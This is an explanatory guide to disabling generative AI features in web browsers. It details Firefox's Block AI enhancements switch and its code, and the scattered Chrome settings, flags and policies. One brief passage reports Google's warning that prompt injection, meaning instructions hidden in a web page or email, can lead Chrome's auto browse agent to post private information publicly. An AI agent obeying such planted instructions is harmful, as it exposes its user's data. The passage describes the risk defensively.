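# Turning off AI in web browsers: Firefox's single switch compared with Chrome, Edge and others

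## What AI does in a browser and what turning it off can mean

Browser makers have added generative AI features, which use a large trained model to produce new text, images or suggestions. Google has built its Gemini assistant into Chrome, Microsoft has built Copilot into Edge, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, offers a chatbot, page summaries and several smaller tools. Some users want none of these features. In February 2026, with Firefox 148, Mozilla added a single setting, Block AI enhancements, which blocks the browser's current and future generative AI features. Chrome, Edge and other browsers have their own controls. These controls are hard to compare because "off" can mean several things and browser makers disagree on what counts as AI.

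### The kinds of AI in a browser

A sidebar chatbot answers typed questions in a panel beside the page. Firefox users choose which chatbot appears there. Mozilla's announcement of the new settings, *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, lists Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Le Chat Mistral among the options.

When a Firefox user clicks and holds a link, a preview appears with a few key points, which a model writes after reading the beginning of the linked page, according to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*. This can save the user from having to open the page. Firefox also suggests names for tab groups, based on the tabs' titles, and other open tabs to add to them. It translates web pages and drafts descriptions ("alt text") of images that a user adds to a PDF, for people who cannot see them. Chrome offers writing help through Help me write, one of about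 fifteen entries in the list of Chrome's generative AI features that Google provides for administrators.

Of the AI features in browsers, assistants that act on pages can do the most. In January 2026 Google announced auto browse, an assistant of this kind, as part of Gemini in Chrome. The user describes a task, such as booking a hotel or filling a shopping cart, and approves a plan, and Gemini then scrolls, clicks and types in a tab. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, it can reach every site the user can, including those where the user is signed in, though it may hand back control for steps such as completing a payment. Google also warns of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them, for example by posting private information in public. For someone who believed AI was off,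 a leftover assistant that can open their bank account is therefore much worse than a leftover tab-naming tool, which is only a nuisance.

### Where the model runs and what leaves the computer

An on-device model is a file that the browser downloads and runs on the user's own machine. A cloud model runs on a company's servers, so the browser has to send it the data it will work on. On-device processing sends no data to servers, according to Mozilla's *On-device AI models in Firefox*. Firefox uses small on-device models to translate pages and draft alt text for PDFs. Under Mozilla's *Firefox Privacy Notice*, the page content, PDFs, images and tab addresses involved stay on the device unless the user explicitly consents otherwise.

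Firefox still has to download its model files from a store run by Mozilla or by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it keeps a local copy. The host can therefore see that a computer requested a model, but not what the user later does with it.

Chrome's on-device model, Gemini Nano, normally starts downloading when a web page or other program first calls one of the browser's built-in AI functions, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). Chrome tests the graphics hardware, picks a larger or smaller version to match, and keeps downloading in the background even if the user closes the tab that triggered it. The files take up about 4 GB, and Chrome downloads them only if about 20 GB is free, Google told Android Authority in August 2026.

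People disagree about whether any data leaves the computer when Gemini Nano runs. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* quotes a Google statement that the model powers scam detection and tools for developers "without sending your data to the cloud". The privacy blog That Privacy Guy then pointed out that Google had removed a similar assurance from the description beside Chrome's own setting. The blogger saw three possible reasons: the old text was wrong, the design was changing, or Google's lawyers did not want to defend the promise. None of these is established. Google may instead have removed the text because a website that calls the model gets the answer back, and Chrome does not control where the site sends it. The edit is not evidence that Google receives the data, but users now have to rely on a press statement instead of a promise in the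 settings.

When an AI model runs on a server, some data has to leave the user's device, but the amount varies. According to the October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini in Chrome collects the content and address of the current tab and of any other tab the user has shared, including some content that may not be visible on the page. If the user asks it to find a page visited earlier, it also collects the relevant addresses from the browsing history. Google temporarily logs page content to the user's account. It keeps chats for 72 hours even when the user has turned off the setting that saves them, and it keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years.

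Copilot in Edge can receive much the same material: the page's address, title and content, or a screenshot of the page, and the browsing history. A setting called Context Clues controls this access. Microsoft's *How Context Clues work in Copilot in Edge* says the browsing data never enters the saved conversation, but this does not rule out storing it elsewhere.

Mozilla also has a server-based assistant in Smart Window, an optional type of Firefox window. Requests pass through a Mozilla relay so that the company running the model does not see the user's internet address, according to Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private*. The company's model still receives the question, since it has to read it to answer. Smart Window requires a Mozilla account, and Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* overrides the ordinary Firefox notice where the two conflict.

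An assistant that acts inside the browser may rely on a model that runs elsewhere. Auto browse clicks and types in the user's Chrome, but a cloud model directs it, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026).

### Five meanings of "off"

In the weakest sense, turning off AI only hides its button. A Chrome user can do this by right-clicking the Gemini icon and unpinning it. The August 2026 version of Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* lists the controls that hide the icon under "Preferences", and those that let Gemini see the current tab by default or browse for the user under "Permissions". Changing the preferences does not change the permissions.

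In a stronger sense, turning off an AI feature can mean disabling it, so that no menu or shortcut will start it. Setting a feature to "Blocked" in Firefox both hides and disables it.

Turning AI off can also mean deleting the downloaded model, which people easily mistake for disabling the feature that uses it. A Firefox user can delete a model from the browser's On-Device AI page, but Firefox downloads it again if the user later opens a feature that needs it. Google told Android Authority that deleting Chrome's model files by hand likewise neither disables the features nor prevents future downloads. Turning off Chrome's "On-device AI" setting removes the models and stops Chrome from downloading them again, but Google cautions that AI features that don't use the local model, such as server-based ones, may keep running.

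The fourth meaning is that the browser stops promoting AI features. With Block AI enhancements on, Firefox shows no pop-ups or reminders for them. One Firefox user complained of "unnecessary AI prompts" while grouping tabs, and for that person an inactive feature that the browser keeps promoting is not off in any useful sense.

Finally, "off" can mean that features added later are also blocked. Separate controls for existing features cannot do this, because users cannot set a control that does not exist yet. Firefox blocks new AI features for as long as its general switch is on, but users can still allow individual features.

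### Opt-in, opt-out and the places to refuse

An opt-in function does nothing until the user agrees to it, while an opt-out function runs until the user refuses. Browser AI often mixes the two, so people can describe the same default in opposite ways.

Firefox's AI features start as "Available", meaning the user can see and use them; "Enabled" means that the user has opted in. In February 2026, Mozilla's developer account, Firefox for Web Developers, explained that for tab grouping, Firefox offers the feature, tells a user who clicks the button that it uses AI, and downloads the model only after the user confirms. When stef, a Firefox product manager, invited comments in *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, Nightly being an early test build of the browser, some users objected that AI was opt-out. Another user replied that it was already opt-in, since nothing ran without permission.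 A third thought "Available" was about as bad as "Enabled". Most of this disagreement goes away if the offer is distinguished from the model, since Firefox shows the offer by default but runs the model only if the user opts in.

Gemini in Chrome requires the user to opt in the first time, but after that Chrome shares the current tab by default whenever the user opens the assistant. The blogger That Privacy Guy argues that European law requires Google to ask before it even installs Gemini Nano, but the post cites no ruling to support this legal opinion. In December 2025, a former Mozilla employee asked on hidde.blog for a clear opt-in and said that the browser maker should never undo a user's refusal.

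There are also three places to turn AI off, and they differ in how long the choice lasts. A setting is an ordinary control in the browser's menus that the maker supports and documents. An experimental flag is a control for trying unfinished or changing functions, found on a special page such as chrome://flags. Guides to removing AI often recommend flags, but the developers of Chromium, the open-source code beneath Chrome and Edge, warn that they have never supported flags as a way to configure the browser and may change or remove any flag at any time.

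An administrator policy is set outside the browser's menus, usually by an employer or a school. On Windows it is stored in the Registry, the system's store of settings. On a Mac it is stored in the system preferences, and on Linux in files whose folder determines whether the policy is mandatory or only recommended, according to Chromium's *Enterprise policies*. Users can't change a mandatory setting, but they can override a recommended one, which only sets the default, according to Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers*.

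### Six tests of a full switch

A full switch is a single setting that ordinary users can change to turn off all of a browser's generative AI features, including any added later. Six tests make this definition precise enough to apply to any browser.

1. Ordinary users can reach it. A setting in the menus passes, and a flag or an administrator policy fails. Google has a single policy, GenAiDefaultSettings, that spans Chrome's own AI features and Gemini in Chrome, but it is a tool for administrators.
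2. One control covers every generative AI feature that the maker ships in the browser. A row of separate controls fails, even if together they miss nothing. Websites and other companies' extensions do not count.
3. It covers later features, without a new decision from the user each time.
4. It stops promotion, including pop-ups and reminders.
5. It deletes downloaded models and does not let them return while it is on.
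6. It survives updates, so that a new version of the browser does not reset the choice.

Most of these tests resemble what Mozilla promised for Firefox, which gives Firefox a head start. They are still fair, because each addresses a way AI could remain or return after a user turns it off. Judging the third and sixth tests requires checking several later versions to see whether the browser maker has kept its promise.

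### The dispute over what counts as AI

The second test depends on how AI is defined. Mozilla's AI controls page covers generative AI but not traditional machine learning, the older systems that classify, rank or personalise, which have been in Firefox for years. It also does not cover search engines, so AI Overviews still appear at the top of Google's results, which annoyed at least one user who had blocked everything else.

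Model size cannot be what separates generative AI from other AI here. Mozilla describes generative AI as the kind that uses "large-scale models", yet in its privacy notice it attributes translation and alt text, which are both under the switch, to "small language models". The covered features are instead alike in their output, since each produces a translation, a description, a name or some other suggestion. Chrome's scam detection is hard to place by that criterion because it uses Gemini Nano, a generative model, to do a classifier's job. A user who turns off "On-device AI" to avoid generative AI may therefore lose a security feature too.

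In *No AI\* Here* (2025), Alex Kontos, who develops the Firefox offshoot Waterfox, accepted local translation as limited in scope and open to inspection, but rejected large language models, the kind behind chatbots, as black boxes. This overstated the difference, because a translation model is also a neural network whose inner workings are hard to read. Kontos conceded this in a note the next day and made a stronger argument, that a single-purpose model whose output users can check deserves more trust than a general-purpose model with broad access to their browsing. Waterfox's *LLM Usage Memorandum* (2026) accordingly keeps translation, speech tools, PDF alt text and the ranking of address-bar suggestions, but excludes large language models. Mozilla's switch therefore treats translation and alt text as AI to block, while Waterfox accepts them despite being known for refusing AI.

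Some Waterfox users wanted no AI at all. Kontos (2026), in *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs*, replied that a blanket ban would mean opting out of modern computing. Spam filters, autocorrect, search ranking, face unlock, live captions and traffic prediction all came out of decades of AI research, and almost none of them involves a language model. Kontos also called the blanket position ableist, because translation and image descriptions help people who would otherwise be shut out. The argument works against a demand to remove everything ever called AI, but not against people who would keep the spam filter and remove only generative features from the browser. Kontos's own view on language models is close to theirs.

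Other objections have little to do with which functions run, so a setting in one person's browser does not address them. Kontos reported that some users wanted Waterfox to drop code changes made with AI help, and replied that language models had found more than 423 security bugs in Firefox and that dropping the fixes would leave those bugs in place. A post on hidde.blog welcomed an off switch but expressed concern about other people, such as students who stop reading long texts and voters who read biased summaries.

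## How to block AI in Firefox

Firefox's switch is in the ordinary settings, so nobody needs a flag or an administrator policy to reach it.

### The steps on a computer

Mozilla released the switch with desktop version 148 on 24 February 2026. The current version is 161, which came out on 24 November, according to MDN's *Firefox 161 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026), MDN being Mozilla's documentation site for web developers. To block everything:

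1. Click the menu button and choose Settings. On a Mac, the Firefox menu at the top of the screen also leads there and sometimes calls it Preferences.
2. Choose AI controls.
3. Turn on Block AI enhancements.
4. Confirm in the dialog that opens.

In March 2026, Mozilla's help page listed AI controls on the left side of Settings. By September, Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* listed them inside the general settings panel. A user who can't find them in one place can try the other, or type "AI" into the search box in Settings.

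In an April 2026 copy of the source code that Mozilla publishes, clicking the toggle opens a dialog that lists the features Firefox is about to block. The help page doesn't mention this dialog. Firefox puts the toggle back in its off position and blocks the features only when the user confirms. Cancelling leaves everything as it was. Blocking therefore takes two clicks rather than "one click", even for someone already on the right page. Turning the switch off again takes one click and opens no dialog.

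After the user confirms, the toggle should be on and each feature's menu should read "Blocked". iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox on iOS and computer* recommends restarting the browser so that the changes take full effect.

A user who objects to only one or two features can leave the switch off and choose "Blocked" in the menus for those features.

Some people instead change Firefox's internal preferences on the about:config page, which was the usual method before version 148 but is less reliable. The preference browser.ml.enable looks like a master switch, but julienw's bug report, *browser.ml.enable doesn't control the control menu nor the sidebar's AI chatbot*, says that turning it off left the chatbot in the sidebar and the right-click menu. In another report, *browser.translations.enable=false no longer disables Firefox Translations*, aoia7rz7l (2026) turned off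 the translation preference in a test build, but the translation options stayed in the general settings even though the AI controls page listed translation as blocked. The developer who handled that report closed it as invalid because Mozilla does not support direct changes in about:config and the options disappear when the user blocks translation on the AI controls page.

### Which features the switch covers

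The switch covered five features at launch, and Mozilla has since put three more under it.

| Feature | Under the switch | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Page translation | since version 148 | released |
| Alt text for images in PDFs | since version 148 | released |
| Tab group names and suggestions | since version 148 | released |
| Key points in link previews | since version 148 | released |
| Chatbot in the sidebar | since version 148 | released |
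| Smart Window | by April 2026 | beta, in the US and Canada (September 2026) |
| Speech recognition | by November 2026 | on Mozilla's list of coming features (October 2026) |
| Custom widgets | from version 162 | not yet released |

The fullest version of this list is in Mozilla's *AIControls*, the documentation of a policy that lets administrators set the same controls. Its description of Smart Window is misleading, however, because it mentions only "window arrangement features" and not the assistant. In June 2026 Mozilla's help page still named only the original five, although the code had included Smart Window since at least April.

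A feature can also appear in the policy before it reaches the public. For example, the policy already has a setting for speech recognition, which according to Mozilla's *HWInference* is the on-device part of the Web Speech API, an interface that lets websites work with spoken input. Mozilla's *See what's next for Firefox*, a public roadmap last updated on 7 October 2026, still listed on-device speech to text as a coming feature.

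Custom widgets, small tools that AI generates for the user in Firefox's Widget Studio, require version 162. Mozilla released version 160 on 10 November, according to MDN's *Firefox 160 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026), and version 161 two weeks later. At that pace, version 162 would arrive around 8 December. Users will also have to opt in through Firefox Labs, where Mozilla offers experimental features.

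The switch also turns off the AI that Firefox itself supplies to extensions, though extensions can still use outside AI services.

Firefox hides entries for features that it doesn't offer in the user's region or language, as developers agreed in Mozilla's *Ensure enterprise policy and locale/region restrictions are respected for AI Controls settings*. A missing entry for Smart Window in France, for instance, doesn't mean something has gone wrong.

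### What Smart Window does

Smart Window has more access to a person's browsing than any other feature the switch controls. It is opt-in, according to Mozilla's Smart Window privacy notice. With the user's permission, its built-in assistant can work directly with open tabs and browsing history. For example, it could compare prices and reviews across a dozen shopping tabs without the user copying anything into a chat. It can also summarise pages, group related tabs and help find a page whose address the user has forgotten. It searches the web for current information through a partner, Exa, and shows its sources. The user can turn an ordinary window into a Smart Window and back without losing the tabs.

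In September 2026 Mozilla still offered Smart Window only as an English-language beta in the United States and Canada. Mozilla's October roadmap includes more active functions, such as filling in forms and watching a web page for changes. These would bring Smart Window closer to assistants that act on pages, like Chrome's auto browse.

In the Smart Window settings, users can choose the model behind the assistant or connect their own, provided its address is secure or on the same computer. They can also decide whether Smart Window learns from their chats and browsing, and can delete the "memories" it has formed, one at a time or all at once. The Linux news site It's FOSS, which tried a development version, found that Firefox stores the chats on the user's device.

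People who have used Smart Window should delete its memories before they block it. In the April code, the AI controls page shows the button for personalising Smart Window only while the feature is enabled, so a user who has blocked it would have to turn it back on to reach those settings from that page.

### Firefox on phones

The controls came to Firefox on iPhones and Android phones on 19 May 2026, according to Mozilla's *AI controls are here for Firefox mobile*. Tech Edition's *Firefox adds AI controls to mobile browsers* says they were part of Firefox 151.

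On Android, the user taps the menu button, Settings and AI Controls, then turns on Block AI enhancements and confirms a warning, according to Mozilla's *Control AI features in Firefox for Android*. On an iPhone, the path is the three-dot menu, Settings, AI Controls and Block AI Enhancements, according to iDownloadBlog.

The features on phones differ from those on a computer. At launch, Mozilla named translation and voice search on Android, and translation and Shake to Summarize, which summarizes a web page when the user shakes the phone, on iPhones. Mozilla's Android help page also lists Shake to Summarize, notifications that promote AI, and experiments that involve AI. Firefox removes the user from those experiments only after a restart, so Android users should close and reopen the app after turning on the switch. Each feature on Android is either "Available" or "Blocked", with no "Enabled"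 state.

Mozilla also lets users block voice search. This is surprising because voice search only turns speech into a search query, which many people would consider an older kind of AI.

iPhone users should also look for Quick Answers. Mozilla's October roadmap lists improvements to this feature under its AI heading, but the announcement in May did not name it among the features covered.

### Available, Enabled and Blocked

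On a computer, the menu for each feature shows up to three states: "Available", "Enabled" (after the user opts in) and "Blocked". Blocking a feature hides and disables it, and removes any on-device model that Firefox has downloaded for it.

In its code comments, Mozilla defines "Available" as the state of a feature that is neither enabled nor blocked. Moving a feature from "Enabled" back to "Available" withdraws the user's opt-in and removes the downloaded model, which frees disk space but still lets Firefox offer the feature. According to the same comments, a feature's default state "may be enabled or disabled depending on rollout status". The design therefore doesn't guarantee that, for a user who hasn't blocked AI, every future feature will stay off until the user opts in.

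Three features depart from the usual pattern:

- Translation is only ever "Available" or "Blocked". It has no separate opt-in state, and the code by Mozilla treats it as enabled whenever its preference is on.
- Smart Window can't be switched to "Enabled" from its menu. The user has to start it through a "Get started" link first.
- The sidebar chatbot's menu lists chatbot providers, and choosing one enables the chatbot.

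On a computer that an employer or school manages, a menu may be greyed out because an administrator has locked it.

### What the switch does in the code

In the April 2026 code from Mozilla, confirming the dialog runs one short function, which does four things.

Firefox first blocks each of the six features that existed at the time, skipping any that an administrator has locked. It stores "blocked" as the feature's own value and then runs that feature's blocking routine, as another file from Mozilla shows. The routine for translation turns off the translation preference, shuts down the translation engine and deletes the language files, according to Mozilla's code.

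The function then also stores "blocked" as a global value in the browser.ai.control.default preference. This value matters for future features, since the user cannot have made a choice about them yet.

Next, it turns off the preference that lets extensions use Firefox's own AI. According to a comment, this function has no menu of its own because it is still a trial. So a user who has blocked everything else can't make an exception for it on the AI controls page.

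Firefox records in its usage data that a user turned on the switch. When a user changes one of the individual menus, it also records which feature they changed and what they chose. In the discussion under the post by stef, the Firefox product manager, one user who had blocked all the AI features urged others who did so to leave data sharing on, because Mozilla would otherwise not count them. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), says that about 1% of users turned AI off completely, a figure presumably based on records of this kind.

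When the user turns the switch off, Firefox leaves any features they enabled as exceptions unchanged, returns the others to "Available" and turns the extensions' AI back on. Turning the switch on again blocks every feature, including the earlier exceptions, so anyone who turns it off and on to test it will have to set their exceptions again.

### An example: blocking everything except translation

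Some people who block AI will probably still want translation. In a support question titled *Availibility of non-AI translation*, a user who welcomed the switch was surprised that it blocked web page translation, which is older than large language models, and asked about an older, non-AI version. A simpler solution, described in Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox*, is to turn translation back on and keep all other AI features blocked.

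Suppose that a user turns on the switch, then sets Translations to "Available", and that an update some months later brings a new AI feature. Firefox would store these values:

| Event | Global value | Translation's own value | New feature's own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user blocks everything | blocked | blocked | none yet |
| The user makes translation available | blocked | available | none yet |
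| An update adds the new feature | blocked | available | default |

"Default" means that nobody has made a choice about this feature. It is reasonable to assume that a new feature has this value, since Mozilla's developers started with it in an automated test of the Smart Window menu. The test does not prove what Mozilla ships to the public, but the code for the menus has a rule for the "default" value.

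To decide what a menu should show, the code from Mozilla makes three checks in order, and a yes to any of them gives "Blocked":

1. Is the feature's own value "blocked"?
2. Is its own value "default" while the global value is "blocked"?
3. Does the feature's own code class it as blocked?

Translation passes all three checks. Its own value is "available", so the first check doesn't block it. The second check applies only to features whose value is "default", so the global block has no effect on translation. The third tests the translation preference, which Firefox turned back on when the user chose "Available". The menu therefore shows "Available" and translation works, although Firefox must download the language files again because the switch deleted them.

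The new feature passes the first check because the user has never blocked it individually. It fails the second because its own value is "default" and the global value is still "blocked", so the menu shows "Blocked" without the user doing anything.

The exception works because Firefox stores "available" for translation. If it only erased the earlier "blocked", the value would return to "default" and the second check would block translation again. Mozilla gives a similar reason in a comment in the translation code, saying that an administrator's unlocked default of "blocked" would otherwise prevent the user from turning translation back on.

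These checks control what the menu shows, but not necessarily whether the feature runs. The translation code doesn't check the global value, although its developers noted in a comment that it could. It checks only its own preference, which the switch turns off when the user confirms. A feature added later would not have had its preference turned off at that point. If its developers copied the translation code without adding a check of the global value, the menu could show "Blocked" while the feature still ran. The design lets Mozilla keep its promise about future features, but only if developers implement it correctly in each one.

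### Is the switch on by default?

Two reports on Firefox 148 gave the impression that users don't need to do anything to block AI. The heise article *Firefox 148 brings central AI control and new web standards* says the blocking toggle is on by default. Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* says AI features "are blocked by default and must be opted into".

Both are wrong about the default, because the switch that blocks AI is normally off. Mozilla tells people who want to block AI to turn it on, both on its help page and in its announcement. In the code, a comment in the function behind the switch calls "available" the default state, and Mozilla's comments defining the states describe making a feature available as restoring "factory defaults". The exception is a computer on which an administrator has already set the default to "blocked".

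Privacy Guides was partly right, because several features, such as tab grouping, stay off until the user opts in. Blocking also removes the offer to turn them on. The statement in heise cannot be read as even partly right, and a person who relied on it and never opened the settings would keep seeing Firefox's AI features and the pop-ups that promote them.

### How Firefox does on the six tests

As of December 2026, desktop Firefox passes all six tests of a full switch, though some of these results depend on Mozilla's assurances or its future actions.

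1. **Ordinary users can reach it.** Firefox passes clearly. The switch is in the normal settings on computers and phones, and needs no account or special tools.
2. **One control covers every generative AI feature.** Firefox passes for the features that Mozilla lists, including Smart Window, which it could have left out as a separate product. Captions may be a harder case. The October roadmap from Mozilla includes instant captions for videos and podcasts, and places them outside its AI heading. Captions are new text produced from sound, much like the output of speech recognition, which is under the switch, so leaving them out would be hard to justify.
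3. **It covers later features.** Firefox passes so far. Mozilla has added Smart Window, speech recognition and custom widgets to the controls, and the menu code blocks new features by default while the switch is on. The remaining risk is a new feature that ignores the global value.
4. **It stops promotion.** Firefox passes according to Mozilla's documentation, which rules out pop-ups for AI features while the switch is on. On Android the switch also covers notifications.
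5. **It deletes downloaded models and keeps them away.** Firefox passes for its own features, and a model returns only if the user makes an exception. There are two small gaps in the evidence. If Firefox fails to delete the translation files, the code from Mozilla writes the error to a developer log, where an ordinary user is unlikely to see it. And for extensions, the function behind the switch only turns off a preference. It does not itself delete models that extensions have downloaded, though another part of Firefox may do so.
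6. **It survives updates.** Firefox passes provisionally. Mozilla promised at launch that users' choices would stay in place across updates, and Firefox stores them as preferences, separately from the features themselves. Thirteen new versions followed between February and November 2026, so a user who turned on the switch in version 148 can check the promise by opening the AI controls page.

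## How to turn off AI in Chrome

Chrome has no equivalent of Firefox's "Block AI enhancements" switch, and by early December 2026 Google had not announced one for ordinary users. Turning off all of Chrome's AI requires changing about ten ordinary controls in three places, and removing the last buttons may also require an experimental flag or an administrator policy. Chrome Story's *How to Turn Off Gemini in Chrome (Side Panel and Page Sharing)*, a guide whose steps the site last checked on 9 November, lists six steps for Gemini alone.

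### Which features are on from the start

Chrome's AI features differ in who gets them and in what they do before the user has agreed to anything.

| Feature | Who gets it | Starting state |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | signed-in users in supported countries | button visible, assistant off until the user opts in |
| Sharing the current tab with Gemini | users who have opted in to Gemini | on |
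| Skills (saved Gemini instructions) | adults who use Chrome in US English | arrives with Gemini |
| AI Mode buttons | most desktop users | visible |
| On-device model | computers with enough space and power | on, downloads when something calls it |
| AI in the developer tools | consumers | allowed |

Whether Gemini is available in Chrome depends most on the user's country and account. In August 2026, Google listed well over a hundred countries and territories where adults could use it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Japan, but no member of the European Union. The list may have grown since then. In *Cómo impedir que Gemini lea tus pestañas en Chrome*, published in October, Miranda (2026) explained to Spanish-speaking readers how to restrict Gemini and wrote that users in Spain and the rest of the EU see notices asking for their explicit consent.

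Adults with a work or school account get Gemini in Chrome only if their administrator allows it. Users under 18 can't let it use the microphone or browse for them, and parents of supervised teenagers can turn it off through Family Link, Google's parental control service. Google was bringing Gemini in Chrome to Android phones in the United States in August 2026, and Android Authority confirmed that users can turn it off there.

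Skills let a user save an instruction, such as "explain this page simply", and run it on any page with a click. On 6 May Google (2026) told business and school customers that Skills would be on by default for everyone with access to Gemini in Chrome. An employer who allows Gemini in Chrome therefore gets Skills without having to turn them on separately.

Chrome's developer tools, which programmers use to inspect web pages, also have AI features. According to Google's *DevTools AI features*, the default setting for consumers allows these features and lets Google use the data to improve its models, and human reviewers may read some of that data. Most people never open these tools, so few will notice.

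Google also lists AI-made themes, a tab organiser, tab comparison and enhanced autofill among Chrome's generative AI features on ordinary computers.

### The Gemini button, its shortcut and page sharing

These steps combine Chrome Story's November guide with the names that Google used in August 2026:

1. Click the three-dot menu and choose Settings.
2. Choose AI innovations, then Gemini in Chrome. Typing chrome://settings/ai/gemini in the address bar leads to the same page. Google has renamed this part of the settings several times, so it may appear as "AI" or "Google AI".
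3. Under "Preferences", turn off "Show Gemini at the top of the browser".
4. Turn off the option that shows Gemini in the system tray (Windows) or the menu bar (Mac). The same option controls the keyboard shortcut. Remove any shortcuts still listed.
5. Under "Permissions", turn off "Share current tab by default", "Let Gemini browse for you", "Precise location" and "Microphone".
6. Restart Chrome.

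If the page is missing, the user has probably not signed in to Chrome or does not have Gemini yet.

Step 4 is easy to miss, but if the user only unpins the button, the shortcut (Alt+G on Windows, Ctrl+G on a Mac) still opens the assistant. According to Chrome Story, "Ask Gemini" also appears in the right-click menu and the address bar.

When the setting Google calls "Share current tab by default" is off, a new Gemini chat starts without the page, but the user can still add the current tab by hand, along with up to ten others. Chrome Story calls the setting "Page content sharing" and tells readers that Gemini cannot see their pages once it is off, which overstates its effect.

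Accidentally sharing a tab can expose more than the visible page. If the tab is from Google Workspace, such as a Google Docs document, Gemini may read the whole document directly from the user's Workspace account. Users can also connect Gemini in Chrome to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Google Photos and other services. Google's *Customize your Gemini in Chrome experience* explains how to disconnect them in the Gemini panel, under More > Settings & help > Personal Intelligence > Connected Apps. Because this menu is inside the panel, it is best to disconnect them before hiding Gemini.

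In May 2026, Google described another control on the Gemini settings page, which lets Gemini answer questions about audio and video the user has already played. It was on by default. Google's August help page no longer mentioned it, but users who find it can turn it off too.

These steps don't remove Gemini from Chrome. Miranda concludes that nobody can disable it and that people who object should choose another browser. That slightly overstates the problem for people who have never used Gemini, because it requires an opt-in before first use, so an accidental click doesn't send it a page. Miranda is closer to right about people who have already opted in, because the settings hide Gemini and limit what it receives, but none of them withdraws the opt-in.

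Several other methods don't turn off Gemini in Chrome. Reinstalling the browser brings Gemini back, and removing extensions has no effect because Gemini isn't one. The Gemini switch in Gmail covers Gmail, Docs and Drive, but Chrome needs separate changes, according to Kenney (2026) in *How To Turn Off Gemini In Gmail In Your Google Account*.

### Skills, writing help and history search

Users can delete their saved Skills at chrome://skills/yourSkills by clicking More and then Delete beside each one. This removes the user's own instructions but not the Skills feature or Google's ready-made library.

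In June 2026, Windows Report's *Chrome Is Testing an Off Switch for Gemini Skills* described a toggle called "Enable Skills in Chrome" in Chrome Canary, an early test version of the browser. Turning it off should remove Skills from the Gemini panel and stop them from running. Readers can check for the toggle under AI innovations, though Google may have changed or dropped it since. Chrome 147 and later versions also have a "Skills" flag for people who want the feature early. Setting the flag to "Disabled" would presumably hide Skills, but Google describes it only as a way to turn them on.

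As of August 2026, according to Kenney, Chrome has switches to turn off "Help me write" and "History search" under Settings > AI innovations. The first offers to draft text in boxes on web pages, and the second uses AI to find pages in the browsing history. Kenney lists no such switches for AI themes or tab comparison.

### AI Mode and image buttons

Chrome promotes AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, with buttons in the address bar and on the new tab page. The new tab page also has a "Create Image" button. These are probably the AI features Chrome users see most often, and they are the hardest to remove.

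As of July 2026, users can remove the suggested AI Mode shortcuts from Chrome's address bar by right-clicking the bar and unticking "Always show AI Mode shortcuts", according to Chrome Story's *How to Turn Off AI Mode in Chrome’s Address Bar* (2026). The main AI Mode button may stay.

For that button the same guide relies on flags:

1. Type chrome://flags in the address bar.
2. Search for "AI Mode omnibox entrypoint" ("omnibox" is Google's word for the address bar) and set it to "Disabled".
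3. Do the same with "Search with AI Mode", which removes the entry from the right-click menu.
4. Click Relaunch.

These steps may already have stopped working. Pureinfotech's *How to disable ‘AI Mode’ in address bar and new tab* once recommended five flags, which worked in Chrome 143. One of them, "NTP Composebox", had replaced an earlier flag for the new tab page. In Chrome 151, Pureinfotech found that the flags no longer worked and that the settings had no control for AI Mode. The only method left was an administrator policy, which on a home Windows computer means editing the Registry.

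Yet in late September 2026, *How to remove Chrome's AI Mode & Create Image buttons* (K, 2026) still recommended a flag for hiding both buttons on the new tab page. The two guides can both be right if Google has again replaced an old flag with a new one. A user can search the flags page for "AI Mode" and "NTP" (new tab page) to see whether any flag there works. Google does not support flags as settings, so anyone who relies on one has to check it after every major update and find a new method when it fails.

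Chrome may get more AI buttons. In November 2026, *Chrome Canary tests AI sidebar on the New Tab page* (K, 2026) described a Gemini-powered sidebar with shortcuts to AI Mode and recent history. The sidebar was only in Canary, and Google may never release it.

### The on-device model

Chrome stores its on-device model, Gemini Nano, in a file called weights.bin in the OptGuideOnDeviceModel folder, according to 9to5Google (2026). The 4 GB download requires about 20 GB of free disk space and an unmetered internet connection, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026).

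People can end up with the model without choosing to use AI, because a website can trigger the download. Google says a site can sometimes do this just by checking whether the model is available, if the user's Chrome profile is new and scam detection is active. Google also told Ars Technica that the computer's hardware and the user's account features affect whether Chrome installs the model (*Chrome's 4GB AI model isn't new*, 2026), so one person may have the file while another with the same version of Chrome doesn't.

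Once the model is installed, Chrome looks for a new version each time it starts. Each update is a complete new download, because the numbers that make up a model can change throughout the file. Chrome skips the free-space check when a model is already installed, so a computer that started with 20 GB free may keep receiving updates after some of that space is used. If free space falls below a certain threshold, Chrome deletes the model.

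#### Why deleting the file doesn't work

Deleting weights.bin leaves Chrome's permission to download it, so the next call for the model brings the file back. To remove it for good, the user has to change the setting:

1. Open Settings and choose System.
2. Turn off "On-device AI".

These steps were correct as of August 2026. Some users didn't get the setting until Chrome 149 in June, according to 快科技's *C盘空间多出来4GB* (2026). Anyone who can't find it may need to update Chrome.

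#### What the user loses

The most important loss is local scam detection. Google introduced it in May 2025 with Chrome 137, mainly against tech support scams, in which a page falsely warns of a serious computer fault and urges the victim to pay for a repair or give a stranger remote access. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), of Google's Chrome security team, described pages that fill the screen and disable the keyboard and mouse to create panic. A local model can examine such a page as the user sees it.

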